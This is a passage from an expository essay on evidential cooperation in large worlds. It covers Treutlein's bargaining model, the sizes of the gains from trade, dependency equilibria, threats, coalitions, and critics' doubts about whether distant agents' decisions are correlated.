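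In a simple example without uncertainty, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount they both spend on her values. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns, with x units spent in either universe adding √(2x) to his utility. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. In the Nash bargaining solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which gives her about 11.3 and him about 3.84. Bob spends most of his resources on Alice's values because the first units spent on his values in her universe do him far more good than the last units spent on them in his own.

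Treutlein applies bargaining theory to agents who never bargain, mainly because they need a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it salient too. An agent's choice of a compromise can only be evidence that other agents have chosen the same one if they were likely to think of it. The Nash bargaining solution is simple, and a few plausible axioms single it out. For example, nobody should lose by taking part, no available gains should be left unused, and the result should not depend on the scale used to measure anyone's utility. The Nash solution is also the limiting outcome of a standard model in which players take turns making offers, as the chance that talks break down approaches zero.

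Treutlein also sees no sharp line between ECL and acausal trade, in which agents reach agreements by simulating one another. A player who wants to predict what a similar agent would do if she chose a certain action has to consider how that agent is reasoning about her. He thinks this already resembles bargaining.

The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Treutlein finds it less suitable, partly because of how it treats players with a shared goal. If two players with the same goal divide a surplus with a third player whose goal is different, it assigns half of the surplus to each goal, while the Nash solution assigns two thirds to the shared goal. He also reports that Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, though he concedes that Nash's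 fame and the solution's earlier publication may explain some of this. How often economists on Earth write about a solution is weak evidence about what distant civilisations would find salient. Treutlein calls the inference from one's own choice of solution to other agents' choices a judgement of psychological plausibility, and he doesn't support it with an equilibrium analysis.

Treutlein also had to change the definition of dependency equilibrium to model bargaining. A compromise may call for spending 18.5% of one's resources on someone else's values, and a short list of actions may not include that option. So he lets each type choose from a continuous range, which can include every division of its resources and every way of randomising independently. A player can then believe that if she chooses the Nash bargaining solution, others will too. But with a continuum of options, each action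 can have probability zero even in the approximating sequence, which would leave the conditional probabilities undefined again. His definition therefore conditions on sets of actions instead. Every distribution in the sequence gives positive probability to every open set of actions (roughly, every small range of them), and no such set can have a higher conditional expected utility in the limit than the actions the player takes.

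With the Bayesian Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives every type more than it would get by default, so it is a dependency equilibrium by Treutlein's theorem. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would qualify for the same reason. The compromise is chosen using bargaining theory, and its being a dependency equilibrium means only that some shared beliefs would support it.

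### How large the gains are

Treutlein estimates the gains in a model with two types that are equally common overall and have equal resources. Players may think that others are more likely to share their type. Let c be the probability a player assigns to another player being of the other type. Each player can divide her resources between the two types' values, and n is large enough that her own universe's contribution is negligible.

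Suppose first that utility is the square root of the resources spent, and that every player devotes a share s of one unit to the other type's values. The expected utility from each other player is then

(1 − c)√(1 − s) + c√s.

The two types are in symmetric positions, so the Nash bargaining solution is the s that maximizes this, which is c²/(c² + (1 − c)²). The gain over spending everything on one's own values is √(c² + (1 − c)²)/(1 − c) − 1.

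If utility is instead the logarithm of the resources spent, the best share is simply c. With R units of resources per player, the gain is

[(1 − c) ln((1 − c)R) + c ln(cR)] / [(1 − c) ln R] − 1,

as long as c is at least 1/R. Below that, the types do not trade. These formulas give the following gains.

| Credence in the other type (c) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, R = 100 | Logarithmic returns, R = 10⁹ |
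|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gains nearly vanish once players think that most others share their type. When players have a lower credence c that another player is of the other type, they expect fewer trading partners, and each partner also gives less. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about acausal trade, called this a "double decrease". Each type devotes half of its resources to the other's values at c = 1/2, 10% at c = 1/4, and 1.2% at c = 1/10. For small c, the gain is roughly proportional to c².

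Logarithmic returns diminish faster, so the first resources spent on a neglected set of values do much more good. Types still devote 10% of their resources to each other at a credence of 1/10. As R grows, the gain approaches c/(1 − c), which is 100%, 33% and 11% for the three rows of the table. For small c, this limit is roughly proportional to c.

Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with an idea from the technologist Eric Drexler. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk about the abundance that advanced AI might bring, Drexler (2018) considered two parties competing for resources that are about to grow a thousandfold. If they start out equal and share the growth equally, each ends up with 1,000 times as much. A party that took everything would have 2,000 times as much, but on a logarithmic scale its gain would be only about 10% larger. Trying to take everything also risks a conflict,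 so Drexler argues that both parties should aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the other. He calls the region of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia". Agents in ECL cannot fight over resources, so only part of this argument applies to them. When returns are logarithmic and resources are vast, getting some compromise matters much more than getting a favourable one.

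The percentages in the logarithmic columns depend partly on a convention. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model needs a floor, and Treutlein sets utility to zero at one unit of resources. R is therefore the ratio of a player's total resources to that floor, and a smaller floor raises the gains just as more resources would. The rate at which the gains shrink down each column is more informative than their size.

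A low c is also different from being rare. Suppose everyone knows that three quarters of players are of one type and a quarter are of the other, and learns nothing more from their own type. With square-root returns and Treutlein's weights, the common type gains about 23% from the Nash bargaining solution and the rare type about 55%. The gains from trade shrink when each type expects most players to be of its own type, because each then gives little weight to what the other could contribute.

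Critics of ECL think something like this is likely. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a related argument that the agents whose choices correlate with a given person's either roughly share her values or have values so hard for her to predict that trade would be impossible or very difficult.

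In Treutlein's model, weaker correlation with players of the other type has the same effect as a lower credence that players are of that type. Suppose both types think that half of all players have the other type's values, but that a player with their own values is nine times as likely to be similar enough for ECL. The relative weights are then nine to one, so the bottom row of the table applies to what they expect from the players they are correlated with. Their gains would be 0.6% with square-root returns, and 3.3% or 9.4% with logarithmic ones.

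## What the concept leaves undecided

Critics of ECL doubt that agents who make decisions in similar ways often want different things. Dependency equilibrium cannot settle this, because it allows almost any pattern of correlation as long as each player's action is best given her own beliefs. Mathematicians have worked out how permissive this condition is.

### Counting the equilibria

Correlated equilibria are the solutions of linear inequalities, so they are fairly easy to compute. Dependency equilibria involve ratios of probabilities and therefore quadratic equations, and Spohn complained that "all linear ease is lost". *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) starts from this difficulty and works out how large the set of solutions is.

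Suppose three players have two actions each. The probabilities of the eight combinations of actions must add up to 1, so seven of these probabilities can vary freely. If every combination has positive probability, each player must find both of her actions equally good in equilibrium, which gives one equation per player. Three equations in seven unknowns should leave a four-dimensional family of solutions, and Portakal and Sturmfels prove that they do for generic games, meaning games whose payoffs have no special coincidences. They call the set of solutions the Spohn variety. By contrast, a generic game of this size has at most two Nash equilibria in which everyone randomises.

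For n players with two actions each, the same count gives a family of equilibria with 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions. Two players give one dimension, as in the family of mixed equilibria that Spohn found in the prisoner's dilemma, and ten players give 1,013. If the ten players are interchangeable, only the number who cooperate matters, which reduces the family to nine dimensions but still doesn't single out one equilibrium.

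The equations that define the Spohn variety also have solutions with negative or complex numbers in place of probabilities, so not every point on the variety is an equilibrium. Portakal and Windisch show that in a generic game the real solutions form a set of the same dimension as the variety, though some of these solutions can still contain negative numbers. They also cover actions of probability zero, which the earlier paper had set aside, and prove that every Nash equilibrium lies on the variety. But to make Nash equilibria count as dependency equilibria under their equal-payoff condition, they let the approximating sequence use numbers that are not probabilities.

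Under this definition, the prisoner's dilemma outcome in which Ann cooperates and Bob defects counts as an equilibrium, although Ann gets 0 and could guarantee herself 1 by defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, the equations balance when the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann defects is −1/2. Nobody can hold such a belief, so Spohn's inequality with genuine probabilities is the better definition for ECL.

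*The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (Connelly, Galgano and colleagues, 2025) describes software that computes the equations and dimension of the Spohn variety for any finite game. It doesn't determine which point on the variety to select, but users can add assumptions about which players' actions are independent. For example, assuming that players 1 and 3 act independently given player 2's action adds two equations, which would normally reduce the four-dimensional family to two dimensions. Portakal and Sturmfels had proposed such restrictions to make the problem smaller. To use them in ECL, one would first need a theory of why distant agents decide alike.

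Treutlein mentions a related approach of starting from particular joint distributions, classifying them by their correlations, and asking which ones make cooperation worthwhile. Repeated games also have many equilibria, and "folk theorems" show that players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in them. But players in repeated games can learn from earlier rounds what to expect of each other, while players in ECL have to work it out by reasoning alone.

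### Threats

The Nash bargaining solution selects one equilibrium, but only relative to a disagreement point. Nobody in ECL actually negotiates, so it is unclear what would happen if negotiations failed. As an alternative to using the Bayesian Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, Treutlein examines John Nash's 1953 proposal, in which each player chooses what to do in case of disagreement in order to get a better bargain.

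Treutlein gives an example that amounts to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has an extra, harmful option. Ann chooses the row and Bob chooses the column.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is joint defection, with 3 each. If that is also the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is joint cooperation, with 4 each. In Nash's threat game, however, Bob threatens to punish and Ann threatens to defect, so the disagreement point is −3 for her and 2 for him. Because Ann now has much more to lose if they disagree, the resulting bargain has her always cooperating while Bob cooperates only a quarter of the time. This gives him 4.75 and her 2.5, which is less than she would get from joint defection.

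It is still a dependency equilibrium in Treutlein's model, which treats Bob's randomising as a single action. Each player believes that if they depart from the bargain, the other will be carrying out the threat. In that case Ann can get at most −3, and Bob at most 3.

Ann's belief that Bob would punish her for departing from the bargain is strange, because punishing always gets him 2 and defecting always gets him at least 3. He therefore can't punish with positive probability in any dependency equilibrium. But the definition does not require Ann's belief to make sense from Bob's point of view, so a threat he has no reason to carry out can still keep her in a bad deal.

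Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL. Threats require a commitment to do something harmful if no agreement is reached, which humans often can't make credibly, and it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. Distant agents also make no explicit threats. He still takes the problem seriously, because agents who choose a compromise by imagining how they would bargain may imagine threats too. He suggests that future work review the ROSE value as a possible remedy, but he does not apply it to ECL. The ROSE value is a bargaining solution designed to resist threats, which the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed in 2022.

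### Coalitions

A compromise that benefits everyone can still fail if some players would do better by cooperating only among themselves. The core is the set of outcomes that no such group can improve on for all its members. In one of Treutlein's three-player games, the Nash bargaining solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. But players 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves 5 each by helping only one another, since player 3 has little to offer them. The game does have an outcome in the core, with payoffs of 5, 5 and 3.

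Another of his games is harder to fix. Players 1 and 2 each have three options, which add the following amounts to the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3.

| | Player 1's contribution | Player 2's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Own goal** | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5 |
| **Goal that 1 and 2 share** | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| **Three-way compromise** | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |

Player 3 can add 5 to his own payoff or do nothing useful. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three players pursue their own goals, and the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 both choose the three-way compromise, the payoffs rise to 6, 6 and 17. But if they both pursue the goal they share, they can get 8 each, and player 3 gets only 5.

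Suppose everyone must get at least their Nash payoff. If player 3 gets his 15, at most 12⅔ is left for players 1 and 2 together. If each of them gets at least 5, neither can get more than 7⅔, so both would rather have the 8 from their private deal. So no stable outcome gives everyone at least their Nash payoff. Treutlein considers this strong evidence against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point.

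The private deal is itself a dependency equilibrium, although it costs player 3 two thirds of his Nash payoff. To construct an approximating sequence, take a large k and give probability

- 1/k to all three players pursuing their own goals;
- 1/k² to each of the two cases in which players 1 and 2 keep to their deal and player 3 does nothing useful;
- 1/k³ to every other combination except the deal itself, which gets the rest.

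If player 1 returned to her own goal, she would expect player 2 to do the same, and her payoff would tend to 5. The three-way compromise would get her at most 7, whatever the others did. Both are worse than 8, and player 2 is in the same position. Player 3 expects the other two to continue with their deal whatever he does, so he gets 5 from his useful option and nothing from his other options.

Treutlein's general theorem does not cover this case because it uses the same fallback plan for every player. Here player 1 has to believe that the deal will end if she leaves, while player 3 has to believe that it won't end if he leaves. Spohn's definition allows both beliefs.

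The three-way compromise is also a dependency equilibrium, since it improves on the Nash equilibrium for everyone. It can hold if player 1 believes that if she switches to the shared goal, player 2 will return to his own, leaving her with 4. If she instead believes that he would switch to the shared goal with her, she expects 8 and the compromise fails. Whether a coalition breaks away therefore depends on the same kind of conditional belief that supported cooperation.

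Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists under additive separability, provided that players outside a coalition may respond differently. Instead of having to return to their Nash actions, they may form their own coalitions and choose any compromise that is efficient for the members, but they may not make threats. A group considering a deal assumes the worst of these responses. In the example, player 3 must then allow for players 1 and 2 cooperating without him, so he can count on only 5. The payoffs 8, 8 and 5 are stable by this standard.

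He also suggests a disagreement point that gives each player the most they can secure on their own against such responses. He presents it as a guarantee of stability, but it fails in his own example. Each player can secure 5, and the Nash bargaining solution from there gives 7, 7 and 11, so players 1 and 2 would still prefer their 8 each. A disagreement point in the core does guarantee stability, but then someone has to decide which point in the core to use. It is also unclear what happens when some agents' values are not additively separable.

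### Where the beliefs come from

In all these games, the outcome depends on what players believe about one another and whether they share those beliefs. The model assumes that they do and that they start from a common prior over types. Treutlein calls such assumptions unrealistic for ECL, at least among humans, and leaves open how to relax them.

A deal can be worthwhile for both sides even if they disagree somewhat about how much one side's participation raises the probability that the other takes part. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives each side its own estimate of this increase. In one example, Alice gives up $1 to provide Bob with $5, and Bob gives up $2.33 to provide Alice with $2.33. If both put the increase at 50 percentage points, each expects to gain about $0.17. Alice needs an estimate of at least 43 points for the deal to be worthwhile, and Bob needs about 47. If Alice's estimate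 is only 40, she has no reason to take part, however confident Bob is.

A single joint distribution also makes evidence mutual, so if Ann's action is evidence about Bob's, Bob's must be evidence about Ann's. Supporters of ECL doubt that this always holds. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies from 2024, includes the case of a distant superintelligence that already knows what people on Earth will do. Its choice gives it no further evidence about theirs, though their choices may still be evidence about its own.

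The same text describes a circle in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's, but never the other way round. It recommends that Alice help Charlie. The reasoning seems to be that if Alice helps the agent whose choice is evidence about hers, Bob probably follows the same rule and so helps Alice. Dependency equilibrium can't represent this circle because the agents don't share one set of beliefs.

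Better reasoning might not bring the agents' beliefs together. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's point that EDT relies on an agent's conditional credences, not on observed frequencies. Experience corrects conditional predictions much less than ordinary ones. If Ann cooperated and could see what Bob did, she would learn something about what he does given her cooperation, but nothing direct about what he would have done had she defected. Two agents could therefore agree on every fact they have observed and every theorem they have proved, and still disagree about whether their choices are correlated, without either having made a mistake. They might then fail to cooperate even though both wanted to.

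In ordinary interactions, agents could occasionally try the other action and see what happens. But that might disrupt working cooperation, and agents beyond one another's causal reach never see the result. More hopefully, good reasoners may converge on similar methods of prediction because some methods work better. Nearly everyone agrees that an exact copy will do the same thing, but it is much less clear that this agreement extends to complicated minds reasoning about one another's reasoning.

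Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that agents who follow EDT will seek evidence about whether they are correlated strongly enough for a deal, if it is easy to get and could change their decision. Where such evidence exists, their estimates can converge. The evidence has to be about the correlation, because evidence about what the others will do can destroy the correlation, as the postal worker's forecasts did in Oesterheld's story.

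Even if agents agreed about their correlations, those correlations would be of little use if they held mainly between agents with the same values. DiGiovanni finds this plausible, which is partly why he doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans, early AI systems or probably even advanced superintelligences. Jim Buhler explains one way this could happen in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he wrote in 2023 and published later with the warning that it may not reflect his current views. He argues that two agents' choices are correlated only if the agents share a decision theory, process evidence in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence. Such agents most likely have a common origin, which tends to give them common values. He asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to decide like Alice before lunch or like a random believer in ECL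 from elsewhere in the universe.

Buhler's comparison with Alice before lunch illustrates his point, but it doesn't settle what share of all the agents correlated with her have different values. Alice before lunch is only one agent, while an enormous number of distant agents may each be slightly correlated with her. Buhler admits that the gains could be large even if only a tiny share of the correlated agents have different values. In Treutlein's model, however, large numbers are not enough if her choices are much more closely correlated with those of agents who share her values.

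One reply in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* is that the agents someone can cooperate with may be few and unusual but still have values that roughly represent those of a larger group, such as all civilisations that arose through evolution. Buhler rejects this kind of assumption, though neither side has data on it. He thinks only a narrow range of histories would make a distant agent decide as Alice does, and that those histories would also shape what the agent wants.

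The other reply is that agents do not need to face similar concrete choices. They could all make the same abstract commitment, to do their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. This would work if the commitment is salient to many kinds of agents, they are able to make it, and they are in similar positions when deciding whether to make it. According to the FAQ, Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as multiplying the resources behind them by 1.5 to 5.

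In a comment below the text, one reader doubts that humans can make such a commitment, because intending to help others later is different from doing it. When the time comes, the person faces a specific choice with its own drawbacks. Helping then may be evidence that others in the same situation help too, but it may not be evidence about who made the original commitment, since the person already knows how they decided. The more specific the later choice is, the fewer agents elsewhere face anything like it. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would have less trouble. Finnveden argues that if an EDT agent did this, its successor would keep trying to benefit those the original agent was correlated with at the time of the change.
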